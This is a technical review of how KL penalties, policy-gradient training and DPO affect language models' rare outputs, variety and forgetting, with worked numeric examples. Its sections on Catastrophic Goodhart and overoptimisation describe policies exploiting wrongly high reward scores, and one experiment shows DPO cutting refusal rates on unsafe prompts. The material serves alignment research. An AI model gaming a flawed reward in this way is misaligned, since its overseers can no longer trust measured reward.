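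Forward KL doesn't guarantee variety among good responses either. Suppose the reference model puts 1% of its probability on a response with a reward of 1 and the rest on responses with a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the forward-KL target puts about 90% of its probability on the better response, compared with 99.6% for reverse KL. At β = 0.01, the forward-KL figure rises to 99%. Both targets concentrate on the same response as β shrinks, but forward KL does so more slowly.

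### Tests of other divergences

Both directions of KL belong to a larger family, the f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing u log u for f(u) gives the reverse KL, and −log u gives the forward KL. In 2023, f-DPO extended DPO to this family, partly in the hope of avoiding reverse KL's mode-seeking. In the DPO loss, the implied reward β log ρ becomes β f′(ρ), where ρ is still π/π_ref. For forward KL that is −β/ρ.

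A divergence's name does not reliably indicate how much probability it leaves in the tail. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric in its two distributions and has a reputation for covering mass, but in the β = 1 example, solving the same condition with the JS function leaves the output at −10 with about a billionth of its reference probability, far less than under reverse KL.

Another option is to add a bonus for entropy, with weight η, to the usual reverse-KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the resulting target:

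$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}\right)$$

Slocum and colleagues proposed an entropy-controlled version of DPO with separate weights for variety and for closeness to the reference model. It follows from solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry formula. The entropy bonus weakens the effect of rewards and flattens the reference distribution. If the two weights, β and η, are equal, a response that was 10,000 times rarer in the reference model than another of equal reward becomes only 100 times rarer. This makes unusual answers more likely, whether they are good or bad.

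The more recent experiments mostly concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker scores the answers. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sampled the starting model eight times on each prompt. They applied a forward-KL or JS term to stored correct responses for prompts the model already solved reliably, and used the reward alone on harder prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird (the training domain), Spider (queries from other domains) and mathematics. Pass@16 is the percentage of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, and the mathematics column averages similar scores for 8 to 64 attempts.

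| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the two directions of KL gave almost identical pass@16 scores, both below the starting model's. The large differences appeared outside the training domain. But the forward-KL and JS runs, unlike the reverse-KL runs, also rehearsed correct answers that the starting model had written, so the experiment supports the whole method more strongly than it supports forward KL by itself.

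Restricting the penalty to correct responses also addresses the unwanted tail. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the forward KL into three parts: one for the total probability of being correct, one for the proportions among correct responses, and one for the proportions among incorrect responses. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the third part has nine times the weight of the second, so the full penalty mostly preserves the reference model's proportions among incorrect responses.

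The proposed method, correctness-conditioned KL, keeps only the part of the KL penalty that concerns correct responses. The optimal model under this penalty is always correct and preserves the reference model's proportions among correct answers, so it matches the filtered distribution that Kruszewski and colleagues aim for. A penalty on the full distribution always leaves some errors in either direction, but many more under forward KL. With a reference model that is right half the time, pass-or-fail rewards and β = 0.1, the error rate at the optimum is 4.8% under forward KL and 0.005% under reverse KL.

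Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, are more pessimistic about penalties in general. They group responses into strategies, such as different methods of solving a problem, and prove that once the reward gap between the best two strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimum under either a KL or a JS penalty puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. The theorem does not rule out preventing this concentration with a large enough β, but that would weaken optimisation of the reward. In their experiments on competition mathematics, runs with either penalty eventually collapsed and lost accuracy. Their alternative, which prompts the model with several solution methods during training and balances progress among them, scored up to 13.4 percentage points higher than the baselines.

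### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

In experiments, reinforcement learning preserves what a model already knows better than supervised training does. This is the opposite of what we would expect if supervised training covers mass and reinforcement learning seeks modes. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured accuracy on others, including two safety tests. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, supervised training on a larger model's answers improved the target task by 11.1 points and lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, improved the target task by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

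They explain the result by adding a second bell curve to the textbook model. The old peak represents existing knowledge, and the new peak represents the task to learn. With a single curve, reaching 90% overlap with the new peak removed 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as the textbook picture predicts. With two curves, forward KL removed 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first largely unchanged.

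The training data matter as much as the direction. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove that forward KL on new data alone drives the old peak's weight to zero, even if the model starts with both peaks exactly right. If the peaks do not overlap and the old one has weight w, the loss contains the term −log(1 − w), which is smallest at w = 0. Forward KL covers the distribution that supplies its data, which here contains no old behaviour. If old data are mixed in, the old peak keeps a weight equal to their share of the training data. The paper's reverse-KL result assumes a target that already includes the old behaviour.

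The KL penalty explains little of the difference in language models. Chen and colleagues removed it and found similar forgetting in all cases except Llama models trained to follow instructions. They attribute the advantage to on-policy data, meaning responses that the model being trained has just written. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also trained without a penalty and reached the same conclusion. In their experiments, SimPO, an offline method that learns from pairs of good and bad responses much as DPO does, caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. The advantage may therefore not extend to DPO on a fixed dataset.

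Shenfeld and colleagues found that the forward KL from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task, best predicted forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Reverse KL explained nearly as much in the image experiment, at 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed the supervised dataset that changed the image classifier least, and training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

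A model can keep its other skills and still lose variety in its responses to a single prompt. Tests of forgetting usually measure accuracy on other tasks, so they can miss this loss. For example, a model that used to solve a problem with either algebra or geometry, but now always uses algebra, can score just as well as before.

In theory, reinforcement learning need not lose this variety. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards and under idealised conditions, it converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model in reverse KL. Suppose ten equally likely correct answers share half of the starting model's probability. A policy that keeps all ten equally likely has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69, while one that always repeats the same correct answer has a reverse KL of log 20, or 3.0. The closest policy keeps all ten, so a training run that ends with only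 one answer has not met the theorem's conditions, for example because it learned from a limited number of samples.

Repeated sampling can also reveal losses on other tasks that single answers miss. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles and found almost no average loss of accuracy on other tasks. Li and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on database queries. When they gave it many attempts at each mathematics problem, its average score fell by eight points. The training tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model can lose solutions it rarely produces with little effect on its usual answer.

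## What reinforcement learning does to outputs it rarely samples

The target distribution assigns a probability to every response, but training moves the policy toward it using only the responses sampled during the run. A response that is never sampled receives no reward, so its probability can change only as a side effect of updates to other responses.

### One policy-gradient step

In a typical step, the policy generates a group of perhaps 32 responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get that response's advantage, A. It then adjusts the parameters to raise the log-probability of responses with positive advantages and lower that of responses with negative advantages, in proportion to A.

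The effect is easiest to follow in a model with a separate adjustable score z for each option. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) derives the changes for a single token. If the policy samples option v and the learning rate is η, then

$$\Delta z_v = \eta A\,(1-\pi_v), \qquad \Delta z_u = -\eta A\,\pi_u \ \text{ for every other option } u$$

Averaging over everything the policy might sample gives a simpler rule, in which a_i is the gap between option i's reward and the policy's average reward:

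$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, \pi_i\, a_i$$

Suppose three responses have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The average reward is 1.2, and subtracting it from each reward gives advantages of −0.2, +0.8 and −1.2. Multiplying each advantage by the response's probability gives average pushes of −0.12, +0.24 and −0.12. The third response is six times as far below the average reward as the first, but the policy samples it a sixth as often, so training pushes both down equally hard on average. For a response with a probability of one in a million, the average push would be about a millionth of the advantage.

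This rule reconciles findings that seem to conflict. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that unlikely tokens produce the largest gradients, roughly in proportion to 1 − π. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the gradient from tokens with probabilities below 0.2 was about four times as large as the full gradient, which is possible because contributions from different tokens partly cancel. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), however, concludes that unlikely tokens receive much weaker updates. An unlikely token gets a large update when the policy samples it, but a small one on average because the policy seldom does. Tokens with a probability of 0.1 are sampled in almost every batch, while outputs with a probability of one in a million may never be sampled.

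### What the samples miss

The chance that an output of probability one in a million is absent from 100,000 samples is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

If an output has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, it takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a theorem-proving model on 9,600 problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 307,000 attempts in all. A kind of output with a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt would have had a 26% chance of appearing at least once in that run.

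Even sampled outputs may gain little probability. He et al. compared the probabilities of attempts at the first 800 problems under the initial and final models. Correct proofs that were already likely usually gained probability, but the least likely correct proofs in each group almost never did, although the proof checker had approved them. He et al. attribute this to the optimiser, since the objective itself does not favour likely proofs. When they gave less likely correct proofs a relatively higher reward, strengthened the KL penalty and made a second pass over each batch, the number of problems solved during training rose from 7,860 to 8,065, compared with 7,707 for the untrained model.

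### How little a leftover tail costs

The objective also gives training little reason to remove the last bad outputs. A policy's value falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*), an identity that *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) also proves. Suppose the target gives bad outputs a total probability of 10⁻⁹, the policy gives them 10⁻⁴, and the proportions within the good and bad classes already match the target. The shortfall is then

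$$\beta\left[10^{-4}\ln\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-9}} + 0.9999\,\ln\frac{0.9999}{1-10^{-9}}\right] \approx 0.001\,\beta$$

At β = 0.1, that is 0.0001 reward points. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average over 1,000 responses is about 300 times larger. Yet at a million queries a day, this policy would produce 100 bad outputs a day, while the target would produce one every 1,000 days.

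The optimum fixes the size of the tail, but training approaches it slowly, and more slowly as the tail shrinks. If good outputs receive g more reward than bad ones, the average update lowers the bad outputs' probability p at a rate of about 2gp². Each tenfold reduction therefore takes about ten times as long as the one before. If going from 1% to 0.1% takes 1,000 steps, going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 10,000. A KL penalty doesn't remove this slowdown, because it too is an average over the policy's own samples. These numbers only illustrate the pattern, because they assume that each class of outputs has its own adjustable logit, and real optimisers also rescale their updates.

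An experiment in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a target may be a poor guide to the course of training. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with three combinations of reward gap and β, whose targets multiply the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by e²⁰⁰, e²⁰⁰⁰ and e⁵⁰⁰⁰. These targets are almost identical in practice, since even the smallest factor is about 10⁸⁷. Yet accuracy levelled off sooner with the larger factors, and the run with the smallest factor ended with lower accuracy.

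### How updates reach outputs that nobody sampled

In a real language model, where all responses share the same parameters, an update based on one response y also changes the probability of another, y′. For a small step, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y') \approx \eta A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$$

where θ stands for the parameters. The dot product is large and positive when the same parameter changes would make both responses likelier. If the policy samples some insults and the reward model scores them badly, the update may also suppress insults that the policy has never written. This is the main reason to expect preference training to affect the tail at all, and the sampling argument does not count against it.

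Training can also generalise in unwanted ways. Rewarding detailed, compliant answers to harmless questions could make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Whether it does depends on which features the two kinds of response share inside the network, which the training objective does not determine.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that training a model on some mathematics questions can make its answers to others less varied. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base and compared the answers sampled during training with an equal number from the starting models. The models in training produced fewer distinct answers, even to questions they had not yet solved. When every answer to a question is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the question contributes no reward gradient, so answers to unsolved questions would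 have stayed as varied as before if questions did not influence each other. The KL penalty is an unlikely cause, since it pulls the policy back towards the starting model. However, the questions that remained unsolved may have differed between the two conditions. The experiment also measured only variety among wrong answers and did not test whether rare harmful outputs became rarer.

A direct test would use a fixed set of bad responses that the policy never sampled in training, some similar to the bad responses it did sample and some very different. Researchers would compute each response's probability just before and just after preference training. They would need to do the same for harmless texts that started out equally unlikely, because a general fall in the probability of unusual text would otherwise look like targeted suppression. A second training run with no bad responses among its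 samples would show how much of the fall came from penalising sampled bad responses. Researchers would also need to estimate the total rate of bad outputs by sampling, since training could make every response in the set less likely while other wordings of the same content became more common.

### Why variety can vanish before the optimum

The rule that makes training slow in the tail also makes it favour whichever good response is already ahead. Sinha, Elango and Liu, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when each outcome has its own score and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward,

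$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\, a_i - p_j\, a_j$$

Suppose answers A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. A and B always have the same advantage, but A starts out three times as likely, so it is reinforced three times as strongly. The table shows the exact solution of these equations as the share of wrong answers falls.

| Wrong answers | Answer A | Answer B | Ratio of A to B |
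|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 |

With a KL penalty, the target distribution would keep A three times as likely as B, but training on reward alone never restores that ratio. The penalty pushes the ratio back toward 3, but when A is 24 times as likely as B, it lowers A's effective reward relative to B's by only β ln 8, or about 2β. That is 0.2 points at β = 0.1 and 0.002 points at β = 0.001. With a small β, a run can therefore lose most of its variety early and end long before the penalty restores any of it.

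If we ignore the effects of shared parameters, the same equation implies that reward training quickly rearranges the likely outputs but leaves the rare ones in roughly their original proportions to one another. For example, when two outputs have probabilities of one in a million and one in ten million, both terms on the right-hand side are tiny, so the ratio of the two probabilities barely changes even if one output has a much higher reward than the other.

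Sinha and colleagues tested the prediction on puzzles for which they could list every valid answer. They trained Gemma-3 4B with a KL penalty, using either GRPO or a version that divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appeared in the sampled group. The percentages are the shares of all valid answers that appeared in samples from the trained model.

| Puzzle | GRPO | Reward divided by frequency |
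|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Weighting by frequency makes a large difference, but the table has no figures for the untrained model, so it can't show how much variety GRPO removed. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares models before and after training. After training, sets of eight samples contained fewer distinct correct solutions beyond the first at all three model sizes tested, even where the chance of finding at least one had risen. However, a solution missing from eight samples may still have a substantial probability.

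In a forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn object to rewards reinforcing an output without limit. In their toy example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for a reward of 0.5. Each time the model samples "wedding", training raises that option's score again, so its probability climbs from 50% to 88% in four steps and eventually approaches 100%. They would prefer each kind of reward to produce a limited total change. One commenter replied that if the options were saving a life and committing murder, a developer would want complete collapse. But average-reward training is poorly suited to producing complete collapse, because it discourages murder less as the model samples it less often.

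### Wrong scores on unrated outputs

A reward model's scores for rare responses are usually extrapolations. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out what this implies in a deliberately severe model, where the reward of one response carries no information about any other. The best guess for an unrated response is then the overall average, and moving probability to it brings no expected gain. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the reference, the true reward can rise by no more than

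$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and q is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and q = 1/1,000, the logarithm is 6.4, so a KL divergence above 6.4 cannot raise the bound. Doubling the data increases that limit by only about 0.7. Real reward models do generalise between responses, which makes the assumption pessimistic, but the predicted dependence on M fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judges. Those experiments measured average reward and therefore say little about the tail.

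Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty may not keep a policy away from responses with badly wrong scores. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Giving probability α to an output that the reference model produces with a much smaller probability q adds roughly α log(α/q) to the KL divergence. That increase is small if α is small, but an extreme enough score can still raise the average reward a great deal.

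Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference model, and a policy raises it to 1/t. The average reward rises by at least about one point for any t. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.013 at t = 1,000 but only 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000, so the rarer and more extreme the scores, the less the policy has to diverge to exploit them. The same is true of any heavy-tailed reward distribution, meaning one in which extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. If the high scores are errors, the policy can have an enormous measured reward and a KL divergence close to zero while its outputs are no better than the reference model's.

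The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not look heavy-tailed. The researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly resembled a normal distribution, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. The highest-scoring text from an adversarial search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the reward by about 0.02 points. Kwa and colleagues also note that their theorem shows that such policies are possible, not that they are the unique optimum, and that bounded rewards rule them out.

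A policy also can't exploit a wrong score until it samples the output that receives it. After that, the output could become common quickly, because an output with an advantage of 1,000 and a probability of one in a million gets the same average weight in the update as one with an advantage of 1 and a probability of one in a thousand. GRPO limits this by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of 32 where the other 31 scores are equal, the outlier gets an advantage of about 5.5, however extreme its score.

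### KL penalties and early stopping

Stopping a run early also keeps the policy close to its reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested what an explicit KL penalty adds. They trained policies against small reward models and used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, regardless of the penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". At a given divergence, it raised the score on the small reward model but not the gold score. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

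More recent results are less favourable to early stopping alone. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stopped all their preference-training runs early and still found that the penalty helped. The table gives the percentage of responses that a GPT-4.1-nano judge preferred to reference answers.

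| Qwen 2.5 size | Supervised model | Early stopping only | Early stopping and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Whether the penalty helped depended on how easily the policy could exploit the reward. When a fixed rule checked answers to school mathematics problems, the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and barely changed the 1.5B model's. When a language model judged the answers, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it.

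Ackermann and colleagues also tried periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy. In theory, i rounds of this have the same optimum as one round with the penalty weight divided by i. But in a summarisation experiment, no fixed weight matched the resets, so two procedures with the same optimum can again produce different models.

All these comparisons use ordinary samples, and two policies that look the same on them can have very different tails. Suppose the reference model produces bad outputs with probability 10⁻⁴. Training stops early for one policy and leaves that probability unchanged, while another policy reaches a target of 10⁻⁹. If the policies are otherwise alike and good outputs score one point higher than bad ones, their average rewards differ by about 0.0001. Removing the bad outputs also adds only about 0.0001 to the second policy's KL divergence from the reference.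 Neither average reward nor KL divergence would therefore reveal that the first policy produces bad outputs 100,000 times as often as the second.

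## Where DPO moves probability

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preference pairs rather than the policy's own samples. Its loss on each pair depends only on log ρ(y_w) − log ρ(y_l), where ρ is again π/π_ref. The loss falls whenever this difference grows, whether each probability rises or falls.

If training halves the preferred response's probability and cuts the rejected response's to a tenth, the loss at β = 0.1 is 0.616. That is lower than the 0.626 in the earlier example, where the preferred response became twice as likely. The loss does not depend on which other responses gain the probability that these two lose.

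### What the shared optimum requires

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but DPO's data determine it only if they include every response the reference model can produce and a chain of comparisons connects each response to every other. The data also need enough verdicts on each compared pair to show the true odds that one response is preferred to the other.

In the earlier three-response example, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and β = 0.5, the target gave responses A, B and C probabilities of 21.2%, 78.3% and 0.5%. If the data lack this coverage and compare only A with B, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that puts 2.1% on A, 7.8% on B and 90% on C, the worst response, then has the same loss as the target.

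Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, note that earlier guarantees for DPO mostly assume that the training data covers enough possible responses, is tightly structured or is collected during training. A million pairs contain at most two million responses, so no practical dataset covers everything a language model can write. If a pair has been judged only once, its loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses widens, and never reaches a minimum. The probabilities of responses outside the dataset depend on how the network generalises and when the developer stops training.

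### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out how one small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities. Writing g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l), and C for a positive factor that includes the learning rate, they get

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

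As in reinforcement learning, the two responses affect each other through the dot product of their gradients. This dot product appears in both equations, so neither probability can move independently of the other, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. If the squared lengths of g_w and g_l are 1 and 4 and their dot product is 1.5, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 0.5C and the rejected one's by 2.5C. The gap between them still grows by 2C, which lowers the loss. If the two lengths are swapped, both responses become more likely.

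Yuan and colleagues trained two models on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with human preferences, and tracked held-out pairs. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses tended to rise together in Mistral 7B and fall together in Llama-3 8B. A rise in both is a problem if the rejected responses are unsafe, and a fall in both if the preferred responses are worth imitating. The dot product grows as the two responses share more tokens, so pairs of near-identical answers are especially prone to entanglement.

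*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Two responses correctly calculate how long a printer takes to print 200 pages, and a reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred response from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the other from −43.4 to −443.2. The preferred response became about 10^46 times less likely. This is a single pair, but *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found large falls for both preferred and rejected responses across a test set, so the effect is not confined to training pairs.

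### When probability goes to the opposite answer

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. It does little harm if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as another spelling of the same word. To see where the probability goes, they used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

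| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (with a leading space), Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", Maybe, No, Never |

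DPO can raise the probability of a token that is neither preferred nor rejected, because of how a model scores tokens. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with a hidden vector that the network computes from the context. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with the preferred token "No" at (−1, 0), the rejected token "Never" at (−2, 1) and a third token, "Yes", at (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), and adding this to the hidden vector changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +1. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

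DPO can also make a model refuse less often, even when no training pair favours compliance over refusal. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used a judge model to mark refusals as preferable. For over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so they used a reward model to choose between them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate on test prompts fell similarly. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

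To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors along each response, giving H_w and H_l, and compute a similarity score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

Like the entanglement equation, the score compares the overlap between the two responses with the size of the preferred one. When the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the probability of preferred responses fell more in higher-scoring sets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits between the two texts did not predict the falls. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

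### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identified another way for DPO to lower the probability of responses it is not meant to penalise. The effect follows from the softmax function. A penalty works like a policy-gradient step of size η with an advantage of −1. It lowers the score of the penalised output k by η(1 − p_k) and raises the score of every other output i by ηp_i, so the most likely of the other outputs gets the largest increase. The table shows one step that penalises output D, with η = 1.

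| Output | Before | Change in score | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.900 | 0.955 | 1.06 |
| B | 0.07 | +0.070 | 0.032 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.029 | +0.029 | 0.013 | 0.44 |
| D (penalised) | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.00016 | 0.16 |

B and C lose more than half their probability, although the step penalised only D. D's probability was already close to zero, so over 98% of A's gain comes from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalised output is less likely. Penalising A instead would lower its probability to 0.885 and raise that of each other output by 9% to 17%.

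If the vocabulary also contained thousands of outputs with negligible probability, their scores would barely change, and the step would multiply the probability of each by about 0.43. The probabilities of a rare insult and a rare compliment would shrink by the same factor. Squeezing therefore reduces the tail's total probability without changing the proportions within it, at least in this simple model with a separate score for each output.

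DPO also trains the model toward the preferred response. If B is preferred to D in the same context, the terms proportional to p cancel and only two scores change, with B's rising by 1 and D's falling by 1. B's probability then rises to 17% and A's falls to 80%, the reverse of squeezing. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred output never loses probability in this setting, where training adjusts only the final layer, so squeezing alone cannot explain likelihood displacement.

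In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) accepts this point but argues that the cancellation is incomplete for whole responses. If the preferred response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the two updates share a context only at their first differing token. After that, the model predicts from different texts, and each penalty can squeeze the distribution in its own context. Ren tested this on a small model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the previous token. The preferred and rejected sequences were both random, so the data contained no real preference. Training on the preferred sequences alone flattened the model's distributions, but training on both made them more peaked.

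### How much the tail moves

Ren trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, Ren tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response, including rephrasings, irrelevant answers and random text. Almost all of these log-probabilities fell during DPO, even for text that resembled neither response in the pair. However, the log-probability rose steadily for the argmax sequence, which contains at each position the token that the model finds most likely after the prompt and the preferred response up to that point. This sequence is not what greedy decoding would produce and need not be fluent, but the rise in its log-probability shows that the model's next-token distributions were becoming more peaked.

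Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, report the size of these changes for Pythia-410M on 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs, relative to the supervised model.

| Response | Change in log-probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | +5.85 | 350 times likelier |
| Preferred | −11.90 | 150,000 times rarer |
| Rejected | −26.35 | 280 billion times rarer |
| Unrelated | −27.55 | 900 billion times rarer |

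Unrelated responses, which no labeller had rejected, fell in probability about as far as rejected ones. Mouiche and Bahi also give a fall of 24.76 for the rest of the distribution, which leads to the same conclusion. The comparison is rough, because longer responses accumulate larger total changes. Even so, the results show that DPO alters the tail by very large factors, but largely as a side effect and not in proportion to anyone's preferences.

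A fall in the probability of particular texts is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Any single unrelated response was already extremely improbable, and a harmful kind of response can take countless forms. The refusal experiment shows that DPO can make harmful responses more common even when the training is meant to make them rarer.

The effect varies widely between models. On Anthropic-HH, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. Pythia-410M is therefore a severe case, and model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the two 7B models behaved differently.

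### Weakening the penalty on unlikely responses

DPO reduces its updates as the gap between the two responses widens, but slowly. At β = 0.1, a pair whose gap has grown by 14.45 log units, the average for Pythia-410M, still gets updates 38% as strong as at the start. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability but that still produce large gradients.

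Gradient-gated DPO reduces the penalty on such responses. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big)$$

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and α and τ set how sharply and where the gate closes. With Mouiche and Bahi's settings, α = 50 and τ = 0.1, the gate is close to 1 for responses well above the threshold and falls to 0.7% for the least likely ones. A second version bases s on the response's least likely tokens. Because the gate slows the growth of the measured gap, it also keeps the upward push on the preferred response strong for longer.

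The next table compares it with other variants on Pythia-410M. IPO trains towards a finite gap instead of an ever-growing one, Cal-DPO pulls each log-ratio towards a fixed value, and DPO-Shift reduces the weight of all rejected responses on the same schedule.

| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
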